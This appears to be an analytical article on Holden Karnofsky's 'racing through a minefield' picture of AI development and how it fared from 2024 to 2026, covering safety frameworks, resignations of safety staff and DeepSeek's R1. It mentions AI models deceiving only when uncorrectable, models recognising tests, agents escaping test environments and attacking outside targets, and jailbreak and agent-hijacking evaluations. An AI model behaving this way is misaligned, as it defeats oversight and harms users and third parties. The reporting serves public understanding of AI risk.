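# How the picture of AI development as a race through a minefield held up, 2024–2026

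## The minefield picture and what it led people to expect

A company close to building very powerful artificial intelligence (AI) may cause a disaster if it moves too fast, but if it moves too slowly, someone less careful may get there first and cause one anyway. Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *Racing through a minefield*, compared this to a race across mined ground in which every runner hopes to be in front, anyone who hurries can set off a mine, and each mine could endanger all the runners.

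The essay appeared on Karnofsky's blog, Cold Takes, on December 22, 2022, about three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It later reached newcomers to AI policy through the AI Safety Fundamentals governance course, whose readings TYPE III AUDIO distributed as podcasts. In the essay, Karnofsky described a danger and what he hoped careful companies and governments would do. These need to be checked separately, because the danger could turn out as he described without companies and governments responding as he hoped.

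Karnofsky came to the subject from philanthropy, where he co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and then Open Philanthropy, which has been among the largest philanthropic funders of work on AI risk since 2015, according to the Berkman Klein Center's profile *Holden Karnofsky*. He sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. In January 2025 he joined Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to work on its safety policy, as Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*. He had married Amodei in 2017, before he wrote the essay. The marriage gives him a large financial stake in Anthropic's success, a point that came up in the 2025 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. The stake is relevant because he hoped in 2022 that careful developers would stay near the front of the race, and Anthropic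 presents itself as one.

### The premises

The comparison depends on three premises that Karnofsky had argued for in earlier essays. A reader who rejects any of them has much less reason to worry about the dangers that the mines represent.

He assumed that transformative AI could arrive this century, and fairly soon. He meant AI able to automate essentially everything people do to advance science and technology, which could speed up progress so much that the world quickly becomes unfamiliar.

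Karnofsky also assumed a serious risk of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. A misaligned system with enough power could defeat humanity outright. He thought this was fairly likely, though not certain, and that avoiding it might take a good deal of extra work.

The remaining premise, ambiguity, is that developers may be unable to tell whether a system is dangerous. Suppose a model deceives its users in testing and its developers penalize the deception in training. The model may learn not to deceive, or it may learn to deceive only when nobody can catch and correct it. The test results are clean in both cases, and the model's behavior differs only when it has enough power that nobody can correct it. Karnofsky called this the King Lear problem, after the king who learned how his daughters would treat him only after he had given them his kingdom.

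This ambiguity also explains why Karnofsky put so little trust in the market. A product that behaves well in ordinary use earns money whichever lesson the model learned. A company can therefore do plenty of honest safety work and remove every fault its customers notice without reducing the larger danger. Because the potential profit and power are enormous, Karnofsky expected many people to press ahead, including some who believed they were putting the world at risk.

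### Cautious actors, incautious actors and containment

Karnofsky divided companies, governments and anyone else who might build or control powerful AI into cautious actors, who take misalignment risk very seriously, and incautious actors, who do not. He offered this as a simplification, and it is a rough one, because a real company may be careful about some dangers but not others, or careful one year and hurried the next. The labels also describe only attitudes, and whether a developer sets off a mine depends partly on luck.

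His basic hope was that cautious actors would always have enough combined power to contain the incautious ones. They could do this by stopping others from deploying misaligned AI, or by preventing such AI from causing a catastrophe after it was deployed.

If containment takes power, and powerful AI is a source of power, then cautious actors who refuse to build AI leave the strongest systems to the people who worry least. So Karnofsky wanted careful developers in the race, moving fast enough that nobody could overpower them but not so fast that they caused the disaster themselves. Critics answer that every additional competitor, however well-meaning, speeds up the race.

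In a longer analysis from September 2022, Karnofsky named the two sides of the dilemma action risk, the danger that your own AI causes a catastrophe, and inaction risk, the danger that someone else's AI does so while you wait. He worked through both with an imaginary company, Magma, which expects to be able to build transformative AI within a year. Magma has six months to two years to make its systems safe before a rival is likely to deploy anything comparable. The scenario also includes an imaginary international agency that tracks dangerous projects and pushes for them to be corrected or shut down.

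At the start of the story, nobody has AI that is both transformative and reliably aligned. Magma concentrates on alignment and security, seeks agreements with competitors, and publishes information that helps others see and reduce the risk. If it succeeds, it has a powerful system it has good reason to trust while less careful developers are still approaching the same capability. It then uses that system to find security holes, watch for misbehaving AI and improve alignment methods for everyone. The story ends well when nobody is likely to deploy misaligned AI and the main worry becomes human misuse of AI.

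Karnofsky listed several ways for this to go wrong. Alignment methods that work on one generation of systems might fail on the next. Attack might be so much easier than defence that a few dangerous systems could do catastrophic harm even if most systems were safe. Incautious developers might spend more and pull ahead. In those cases, he thought the agency should consider asking governments to suppress AI development, by force if necessary, including cyberattacks or the threat of military action. He also allowed that, as a last resort, a careful developer might deploy a system with a real chance of causing catastrophe because others were about to deploy something worse.

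That last case exposes a weakness in the reasoning, which Karnofsky himself pointed out. A developer should deploy when waiting is riskier than acting, but to judge this it must estimate how safe its own system is, how dangerous its rivals' systems are and how soon they will arrive. It has a strong interest in the answer, and if it wants to go ahead, it will find it easy to believe that its own AI is the safer one.

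### What he wanted cautious actors to do

Karnofsky described six kinds of activity and explained why ordinary business would not supply enough of most of them. He called alignment work charting a safe path through the minefield. Developers might build deliberately limited systems, use some AI systems to supervise others, or examine a model's internal workings instead of relying on its outward behaviour. He wrote that even if a safe system took only about 10% more effort than a dangerous one, the situation would be nerve-wracking, because so many developers might decline to make that effort.

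Threat assessment means measuring how dangerous AI systems are and demonstrating it to others. For example, researchers might train a model to show a dangerous pattern of behavior in a form too weak to do harm. Karnofsky thought that proof of high risk could persuade incautious developers to slow down, and that good evidence of low risk would let cautious ones move ahead with fewer painful trade-offs.

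Karnofsky also wanted rivals to find ways to avoid races. He imagined two companies that would both prefer to go slowly but hurry because each fears that the other will get there first and be less careful. Such companies might share safety information, work together or even merge. His September analysis added that they could own shares in one another, so that each gains from the other's success. Competition law stands in the way of much of this, and an agreement to slow down helps only developers who are reluctant to race. By 2025, he told 80,000 Hours that enough developers were eager to race that he no longer saw the race as mainly a coordination problem.

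Selective information sharing requires developers to sort what they know. They should share methods for making AI safer widely, but might demonstrate what the newest systems can do only to trusted parties. They should not share a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who has them has nearly everything needed to run a copy. Protecting the weights from theft by a hostile state could require far more security than a normal company would pay for. The sorting is awkward in practice because a demonstration that frightens one government into caution may convince another that it needs the same technology at once.

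Global monitoring was the most ambitious item. Karnofsky sketched how it might develop, starting with workable tests for dangerous AI. Leading companies would promise not to build or deploy systems that failed the tests, and new companies would feel soft pressure to do the same, since refusing would put off recruits and investors. Governments would then write similar rules into regulation and enforceable treaties, and finally watch for projects that broke the rules, much as the United States watches for secret nuclear weapons programmes. He thought a reliable system could remove most of the threat, and even a patchy one could buy time.

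Finally, he wanted defensive deployment, which means holding an AI back while its safety is in doubt, then releasing it urgently once it is safe, to protect the world against less careful developers' systems. An AI that finds and repairs software flaws leaves fewer openings for a hostile AI of similar strength. A misaligned system would also have more trouble earning money or winning allies if it had to compete with equally capable safe systems. This approach requires speed as well as caution, because a defensive system is of little use if it arrives after the attack.

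### If-then commitments and safety frameworks

In 2022, the first steps of the monitoring sequence were vague. Karnofsky's example of a company binding itself was Google's 2018 statement that it would not design AI for weapons. In 2023, he worked on a more exact approach with METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.

The result was the if-then commitment, which Karnofsky explained for a general audience in the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer promises to have stated safeguards in place if a model reaches a stated capability, and to delay deployment or further development if they are not ready. In his main example, the capability is being able to guide a malicious person, step by step, to a substantial chance of producing and releasing a chemical or biological weapon that could cause a catastrophe. The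 safeguards must ensure that determined users reliably fail to get such advice from the model and that terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal its weights. The developer should not deploy the model, or even keep it in storage, until it can meet both conditions.

The form is politically attractive because it requires little unless the capability appears, so people who expect dangerous AI next year can sign the same promise as people who never expect it. Its weak point is the difficulty of telling whether the condition has been met, which brings the ambiguity premise into company policy. Nobody can run the decisive experiment, which would mean letting amateurs try to build and release a real weapon, so developers rely on easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that fails an easy test is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may still be unable to help with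 the real task. Developers can act when the tests suggest that the capability is near, but then they must defend expensive safeguards against a danger they have not shown to exist.

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. By the summer of 2024, three companies had detailed ones: Anthropic with its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework. Sixteen companies, including these three, had agreed at a summit in Seoul to evaluate their models for severe risks and put the necessary safeguards in place, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024).

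The early frameworks varied in how firmly they committed a company to a specific response when its models reached a given capability threshold. Anthropic's first RSP paired levels of capability with required safeguards, and the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. OpenAI sorted dangerous capabilities into levels and barred deployment above one level and further development above another. Google DeepMind named its thresholds but, at that stage, left itself free to choose the safeguards case by case.

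### The descriptions and the hopes

Taken apart, the 2022 essay yields eight statements that later events can support or undermine. Three of them describe the situation:

1. **Many actors will race.** Companies and governments will see power and profit in being first, and many will press ahead despite the risk. A field in which the leading developers were content to wait for one another would count against this.
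2. **Commercial incentives will not buy enough safety.** Developers will pay for models that behave well for customers. They will spend too little on deeper alignment work, on measuring the danger and on security against states.
3. **Evidence of danger will be ambiguous.** Informed people will look at the same test results and disagree about how dangerous a system is. A clear warning that nearly everyone accepted would count against this, and so would a convincing demonstration of safety.

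The other five are things Karnofsky hoped for:

4. **Company commitments would be hard to abandon**, and would spread from one company to the next by soft pressure.
5. **Commitments would grow into regulation and treaties**, with governments able to detect and stop dangerous projects.
6. **Rivals would strike deals** to avoid racing one another.
7. **Cautious actors would keep a lead and guard their secrets**, above all the weights of their models.
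8. **Developers would use safe AI for defence**, quickly enough to protect others from less careful developers' systems.

Karnofsky did not forecast statements 4 to 8. He introduced the path from company promises to treaties as one vision of how monitoring could come about, and called the whole undertaking hard. He thought it would depend on decision-makers who understood the risks and were ready to act on them, and in 2022 he wrote that "we're unfortunately very far from a world where this is true". In the September analysis, he doubted that heavy regulation would be productive at that point and advised against pushing for a regulatory body yet. He wanted people to prepare the tests, expertise and relationships that such a body would need.

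If many actors race and the market pays too little for safety, broken promises are roughly what one should expect, so a broken promise or a failed treaty does not refute the minefield picture. Such failures do count against the strategy Karnofsky attached to the picture, and against anyone who relied on that strategy. Statement 4 comes closest to a prediction, because he gave a reason for it, which is that people inside a company find it hard to go back on a commitment once the company has made it publicly. He later wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that binding commitments are harder to get right than he had thought.

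The hopes also conflict with one another. Developers who guard their secrets closely are harder for outsiders to monitor. A company that keeps its lead gives its rivals a reason to hurry, but if it gives up that lead to honour a deal, it may lose the means to contain anyone who didn't join.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Simple arithmetic shows why so many of the hopes concern other people's behaviour. The numbers here are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose five developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster. The chance that all five avoid one is 0.98⁵, or about 90.4%, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 9.6%.

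| What changes | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| Nothing: five developers at 2% each | 9.6% |
| One developer halves its own risk to 1% | 8.7% |
| One developer leaves, and four remain at 2% | 7.8% |
| One developer halves its risk, and a sixth joins at 2% | 10.5% |
| All five halve their risk to 1% | 4.9% |

Halving its own risk might take a developer years and a good deal of money, and would lower the total by less than one percentage point. If the other four developers did the same, the total would fall by almost half. Most of the benefit therefore comes from imitation, whether the others follow by choice, under pressure from staff and investors, or because a law requires it. Anthropic is betting on that imitation with its theory of a "race to the top", in which a successful and careful company leads its rivals to adopt its safety practices.

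A developer that leaves the race reduces the total risk more than one that halves its own risk, as long as the others carry on as before. Inaction risk is the worry that they will not. If the departing company's staff and customers move to the four remaining developers and help them go faster, raising each one's risk to 2.5%, the total returns to 9.6%, the same as before the company left. Whether the remaining developers would speed up, slow down or take no notice is an empirical question, and much of the disagreement over whether safety-minded people should work at AI companies depends on the answer.

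A developer can also lower the total through defence. Suppose one developer keeps its own risk at 2% but releases AI that stops half of the disasters the other four would otherwise cause. The total falls to about 5.9%, much lower than it could get by perfecting its own system. Adding the newcomer in the table, at the usual 2%, raises the total by more than the careful company's improvement lowers it, which is why Karnofsky worried about anything that increased the number of incautious actors.

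If anything, assuming independence overstates how much one careful company can reduce the total risk. Developers use similar methods, so a flaw in a shared method could affect all of them at once. In the extreme case, where all five fail together or not at all, the total risk is 2%. If one developer then halves its own risk, the total stays at 2%, because the other four still fail in the same circumstances. Reducing the total to 1% requires a change that all five adopt.

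## Safety staff leave OpenAI and Anthropic, 2024–2026

Karnofsky's strategy depends on cautious people inside AI companies having some say in what those companies do. He expected public promises to bind a company partly because its people would find it hard to go back on them. From May 2024 on, many of the employees best placed to hold OpenAI to its promises left, and a few people left Anthropic. Several said publicly that their employer was moving too fast.

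### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out within four years how to control AI far more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The promise mattered because alignment researchers test their methods by training and running large models, so they compete for chips with the people building the next product.

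Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI split the team among other groups. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). He added that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Days later, Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and never came close to supplying the 20%.

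The wording allowed for the possibility that OpenAI planned to supply most of the computing power towards the end of the four years, but the company broke up the team after ten months. A leading developer had made a public, numerical promise, and the researchers it was supposed to benefit had no way to enforce it. This is early evidence against the hope that company commitments would be hard to abandon.

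Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI's governance team in spring 2024, told Fortune (2024) that August that about 30 people at the company had once worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that about 16 remained. AGI means AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people. He could not speak for everyone who had left, but he suspected they shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on the risks, and said the communications and lobbying departments had a growing say in what was fit to publish.

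### October 2024 to July 2026

In October 2024 OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world could cope with the systems OpenAI was trying to build. The team's senior adviser, Miles Brundage, resigned after more than six years and said that OpenAI was not ready, Garrison Lovely reported in Obsolete's *End of an Era*. Brundage also wanted more freedom to publish. In March 2025 he accused OpenAI of rewriting the history of its approach to safety, Fortune (2025) reported. He objected that a new company statement leaned towards releasing models unless there was overwhelming evidence of immediate danger. If evidence of danger is usually ambiguous, as Karnofsky assumed, a developer following this rule will almost always release.

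Rosie Campbell, another OpenAI safety researcher, left soon after Brundage. She had concluded she could do more from outside, according to TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI*. In January 2025 Steven Adler announced that he had left too, calling the race to AGI a very risky gamble, as Fortune (2025) reported. Adler reasoned, much like Karnofsky, that even if a company sincerely wants to be responsible, others can cut corners to catch up, which pushes everyone to go faster.

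More departures followed in 2026. In February Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team, warning that "the world is in peril". He wrote of pressure to set aside what matters most, but named no decision he thought Anthropic had got wrong. He also wanted to study poetry. The same month OpenAI dissolved its small Mission Alignment team and gave its leader, Joshua Achiam, the title of chief futurist. By July Achiam had told colleagues he was leaving after nine years of safety research.

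Johannes Heidecke, who had run OpenAI's safety systems for two years, also left that month. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* recounts that OpenAI had just merged its safety and research teams under Mia Glaese, whose new title is VP of Research and Safety. Glaese reports to Mark Chen, the chief research officer. In the memo announcing the change, quoted in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, Chen wrote that the demands on safety were increasing because "we are training models at a much faster cadence" and releasing them sooner.

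A merger like this could help safety researchers learn of problems earlier and fix them more easily, because they sit with the people training the model. But the executive who hears their objections is also responsible for getting the research done, so an objection that would delay a launch has no separate way to reach the company's leaders. Chen's memo makes this more worrying, because faster releases leave less time for objections.

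### Jacob Coxon and his colleagues' replies

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning and leaving the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. His work was therefore on making models more capable, although people often count him among the departing safety staff.

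"Neither company is acting responsibly," Coxon wrote, but his complaints about the two differed. According to Fortune (2026), he said OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understood the risks well and were locked in a race. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) explained that he thought the safety work at both companies was too weak for the pressure it was under, though he did not call it fake. The article also said he did not think private companies should decide alone whether to build such systems. In a passage that CTech quoted, he wrote that stopping a global race might take "costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

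Coxon gave more detail to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. He had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any of his shares vested, so he had nothing to gain from talking up its value, though he still held equity in OpenAI. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought his colleagues' fear of OpenAI and China was sometimes excessive and helped them justify pressing ahead.

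Critics complained that he had revealed no specific wrongdoing and nothing that was not already public, according to a second Fortune article (2026). That is a fair description of his post, and it limits what the post can show about Anthropic's conduct. The post is better evidence of what people in the companies believe, and colleagues who had stayed in their jobs supported his account of those beliefs.

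Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and estimated the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far beyond human ability, and that the company was not clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising advanced models, added that more senior employees were generally more worried. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) carried both statements. Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

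Hubinger's 10% is a personal judgment, and nobody can measure such a probability. The Next Web noted that many serious researchers put it far lower, some close to zero. His remark about the missing plan is more informative, because he runs the work and would know. It also suggests that he and Coxon disagree mainly about what to do next.

### David Robinson and OpenAI's answer

Less than four weeks later, David Robinson resigned from OpenAI and explained why in The Atlantic. According to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, he had overseen the writing of safety reports for 12 major launches and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework. He was therefore unusually well placed to compare OpenAI's written rules with its practice.

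Robinson criticized the method OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a model, looks for problems and improves its safeguards in response. He wrote that this "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reproduced the passage from TechCrunch. In Karnofsky's terms, a company working this way finds mines by setting off small ones, and can continue only while they stay small. Robinson cited that summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's AI agents had escaped their test environments and attacked outside targets.

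Robinson wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear plants or airlines, with several layers of safeguards so that one person's mistake could not lead to disaster. He described his former colleagues as smart people who tried to make good choices, and blamed OpenAI's sprint "from one launch to the next", as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. The nuclear comparison is limited because reactor engineers know fairly well what a safe reactor looks like, whereas Robinson wrote in his own essay that the AI industry had not even defined alignment yet. He also warned that models increasingly notice when someone is testing them and might behave differently afterwards. Extra safeguards help against human error in the test environment, but they help less when a model can recognise the test.

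OpenAI answered that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. That same week it had shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed its own safety tests, which made the answer somewhat more credible. Robinson maintained that the "culture is broken" when he spoke to NPR's Scott Simon (2026) a week later, in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*.

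### Whether to stay or leave

On October 8, 2026, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), an open letter to researchers he had trained and others who had built on his work. He acknowledged real reasons to stay, above all access to far more information and resources than the public has, but judged that safety work inside the companies was failing to slow a dangerous race. He rejected the argument that each company, or the United States, must win that race because its rivals would be worse. In his view, none of the companies is prepared to build AI safely, and neither the United States nor its rival country is either.

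Karnofsky had argued the opposite in his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. He said that people at a leading company can try out safety measures on the newest models and find ones cheap enough for competitors to copy. He also thought that a careful company would slow the others very little by dropping out, because many developers were eager to race anyway.

Karnofsky and Bengio both have an interest in the answer, Karnofsky through Anthropic and Bengio through LawZero, a non-profit he founded that is trying to build AI that is safe by design. Bengio's letter is also a recruiting appeal. He wrote that the governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work, but that it lacked time and people. His offer still answers the practical objection that safety researchers have nowhere else to go.

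Karnofsky's argument works only if the company gives its safety staff resources, listens to what they find and has rivals who copy the results. The Superalignment team did not get the resources. On listening, the shelved Astra launch is the best evidence in his favor, because people inside OpenAI had to design and run the tests that the model failed. But after the summer's incidents, another failure would have been very damaging for OpenAI, so fear of publicity may have influenced the decision as much as the staff did. Jasper Jackson argued in Transformer that scrapping the model looked like a good decision, but that OpenAI should not have been the one to make it. As for copying, OpenAI published a safety framework three months after Anthropic did, and Google DeepMind followed five months later, though OpenAI has since loosened its framework.

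Bengio's claim that work inside the companies has not slowed the race is well supported. Hubinger has no finished plan, and Chen described training as speeding up. It is much less clear that leaving slows the race. OpenAI lost a large part of its long-term safety staff in 2024 and was training and releasing models faster in 2026. Bengio could reply that people left in ones and twos over two years, and that a large group leaving together would have a different effect. Nobody has tried that, so its effect is unknown.

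The letter also doesn't consider the departing employee's job. A company loses a little speed when a pretraining researcher like Coxon leaves, but when someone who tests models for danger leaves, it may lose some of its ability to notice danger and no speed. Suppose, using the invented numbers from the worked example, that one of the five developers loses its safety staff and its risk rises from 2% to 3%. The total risk rises from 9.6% to about 10.5%. To make up for this, the people who left would have to reduce the risk at each of the other four from 2% to about 1.75%, through research, public pressure or new laws. That reduction is small, but it has to happen at all four developers, and someone working quietly elsewhere is unlikely to achieve it.

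Many employees seem to stay for a reason that neither man would endorse. Coxon told TIME, in an interview reprinted by The Bhutanese, that many colleagues agreed with him about the danger but had settled into "this atmosphere of almost resignation". They assumed the race would go on regardless and tried to make their own part of it as safe as they could. Each of them may be right that one more resignation would change nothing, but a thousand people who stay for this reason could have a great deal of influence if they acted together.

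In July 2026, staff did act together, without resigning. Over 1,100 people at the leading companies signed a letter urging the US government to back tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. They included OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's founders, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. A company would find it hard to dismiss that many people as disgruntled. But their appeal to the government suggests that even very senior staff did not expect to slow their own companies from within.

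### What the departures changed

The clearest change in company conduct concerned employees' right to speak out. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit papers allowed it to cancel the vested equity of departing employees who refused to promise never to criticise it. Kokotajlo had refused to sign. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised, and the company dropped the terms and released most former employees from such promises. In June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked the companies to protect staff who raise concerns. They noted that ordinary whistleblower law mostly covers illegal acts, while much of what worried them was legal. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, protects some employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks. The people who left had helped make the case for such protection, though many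 others also shaped the law.

According to Lichtenberg's comparison, Leike's post drew 6.1 million views in 2024, Sharma's drew about 1 million within 48 hours in February 2026, and Coxon's drew more than 100 million within days. Within about two days of Coxon's post, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development, and a former British Treasury minister had called for a treaty on superintelligence. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI also called for a slower pace within days.

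Coxon's argument was much the same as Leike's, so the argument alone cannot explain the difference. Lichtenberg points to public anger over data centers, which had grown into majority opposition early in 2026. By September, 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey did not think building them rapidly was a good thing. He also warns that ideas can spread through repetition, whether or not they are true. Other factors were the July letter, the summer's incidents and the alarm that OpenAI's leaders had expressed days before Coxon left. His resignation probably made the political response earlier and louder, but other causes were already driving it.

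No binding rules had resulted by early October. Japan Today reported that AI executives committed to internal controls and outside assessors after a White House meeting, and that President Trump remained firmly against regulation.

### Departures as evidence of lost influence

The departures had different causes. Scott Aaronson, a member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that his two-year leave from his university was about to end anyway, and that he meant to spend his remaining months at OpenAI on watermarking, a way of marking text as machine-written. Caitlin Kalinowski resigned from OpenAI in March 2026 amid a dispute over its deal with the Pentagon, as Gizmodo's *There Was Just an Unusually Unsettling Pentagon-Related Resignation at OpenAI* recounts. That dispute had little to do with misalignment. According to Bot Mutiny, the Wall Street Journal reported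 in 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers over an alleged leak. Bot Mutiny found no reported link between the dismissals and Robinson's exit.

The available counts are also rough. Kokotajlo's drop from about 30 people to 16 is one former employee's estimate. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* counts Heidecke as the fifth or sixth senior safety leader to leave OpenAI in two years, depending on whom one includes. Neither source gives a departure rate for comparable staff in other departments, and turnover is high across OpenAI. Robinson could call himself one of its longest-serving employees after three and a half years, partly because the company had hired so rapidly. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated in 2025 that Anthropic kept 80% of its recent hires over two years and OpenAI 67%. Those figures cover all staff and don't show why people left.

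Someone who leaves one company can still influence the field. Within weeks of leaving OpenAI, Leike joined its competitor Anthropic, where he continued to lead alignment research. If Anthropic is the more careful of the two, such moves put more cautious people where managers may listen to them, but leave fewer at the company that needs them most. Sutskever founded a new developer, Safe Superintelligence, which added another competitor to the race.

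Departing employees' accounts of their work are better evidence than the number who left. Leike described a shortage of computing power, and Kahn's sources confirmed it. Kokotajlo described interference with publication. Robinson, who had drafted the rules, said the company was in too much of a hurry to take the care he thought necessary. Together, these accounts make a fairly strong case that safety staff had lost influence at OpenAI. Another former OpenAI employee told Obsolete in 2025 that information about safety procedures was so compartmentalised that it was never clear what the company had promised, whether it had done it, or who was working on it. Coxon offered nothing comparable about Anthropic.

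## DeepSeek and the growing number of developers near the frontier

A company that listens to its safety staff still controls only its own models. On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou that grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, released R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. OpenAI had released the full version of o1 only the month before. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI kept o1 on its own servers and hid most of the written reasoning from users. DeepSeek released R1 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify, and published a paper explaining the training method.

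### What R1 cost and how Americans reacted

News reports often put the cost of R1 at less than $6 million. The figure came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model it later turned into R1. Training V3 took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, which at an assumed rent of $2 an hour comes to $5.576 million. DeepSeek said in the report that this left out earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out salaries and the cost of buying the chips. In September 2025 DeepSeek disclosed in Nature that turning V3 into R1 had cost a further $294,000. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history.

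Nobody could have built R1 from nothing for $6 million. But a developer that reads DeepSeek's papers doesn't have to repeat all of DeepSeek's research, so its cost of catching up is closer to the cost of the final training run.

On January 27 Nvidia's shares fell 17%, erasing almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss of any company up to then. American technology stocks together lost about $1 trillion, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026). Investors feared that good models would now need far fewer chips. Meta and Microsoft kept to their plans for record spending on data centers anyway.

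President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry. Sam Altman of OpenAI welcomed the competition and said the company would bring some releases forward. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that America's lead "is not wide and is narrowing", and asked for relief from state AI laws and freedom to train on copyrighted work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for tighter export controls on chips. He thought V3 was about as good as American models seven to ten months older, and that its low price mostly followed the usual fall in costs. He reasoned that companies would spend any savings on larger models, so the supply of chips would still decide whether China could catch up. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had similarly said that his company's main problem was the chip bans, not money.

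OpenAI wanted to develop AI faster, and Anthropic wanted to slow its rival. Neither proposed slowing its own development. This fits the picture of a race through a minefield, in which developers would be expected not to slow down when a rival suddenly appears close behind.

### Safety tests of DeepSeek's models

Within two weeks of R1's release, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania drew 50 harmful requests at random from HarmBench, a public test set, and used an automated method to get around the model's refusals. R1 complied with all 50, and an early version of o1 complied with 26%. Weak safeguards were not unique to Chinese models, since Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B complied with 96%. Amodei said that R1 had also done worse than almost any other model in Anthropic's tests of whether a model gives out dangerous information about biological weapons, though he did not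 think it was dangerous yet.

In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran the fullest early test, comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests to get past a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions where a user's AI agent will encounter them. Agents running on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords.

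CAISI is not a neutral party. President Trump's AI Action Plan had ordered the evaluation, and the Commerce Secretary announced the results with the words "American AI dominates". Still, its jailbreaking result agrees with Cisco's, and the gaps between DeepSeek and the American models are too large for the choice of benchmarks to explain easily. But both tests measure how well a model resists misuse by people, not whether it has aims of its own, which was Karnofsky's main worry. They suggest that DeepSeek was less careful than its American competitors about ordinary safeguards, but leave its attitude to misalignment unknown.

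The tests also did little to deter customers. By the time CAISI published its evaluation, downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January. A company that wants a cheap model to summarize documents may not care how the model responds to someone planning a terrorist attack.

### What Chinese developers have promised

Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, was one of the sixteen companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. That December, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Huawei, signed commitments drafted by the AI Industry Alliance of China. They promised to test their models for weaknesses, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about risks and limits. This is some evidence for Karnofsky's hope that promises would spread among companies. But the Chinese commitments set no capability level at which a developer must stop, so they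 lacked the part of an if-then commitment that could delay a release.

In a safety evaluation published with the Nature paper, DeepSeek rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about level with an early version of GPT-4o. DeepSeek thought R1 was much safer behind an outside filter for risky requests, but someone who downloads the weights can leave the filter off.

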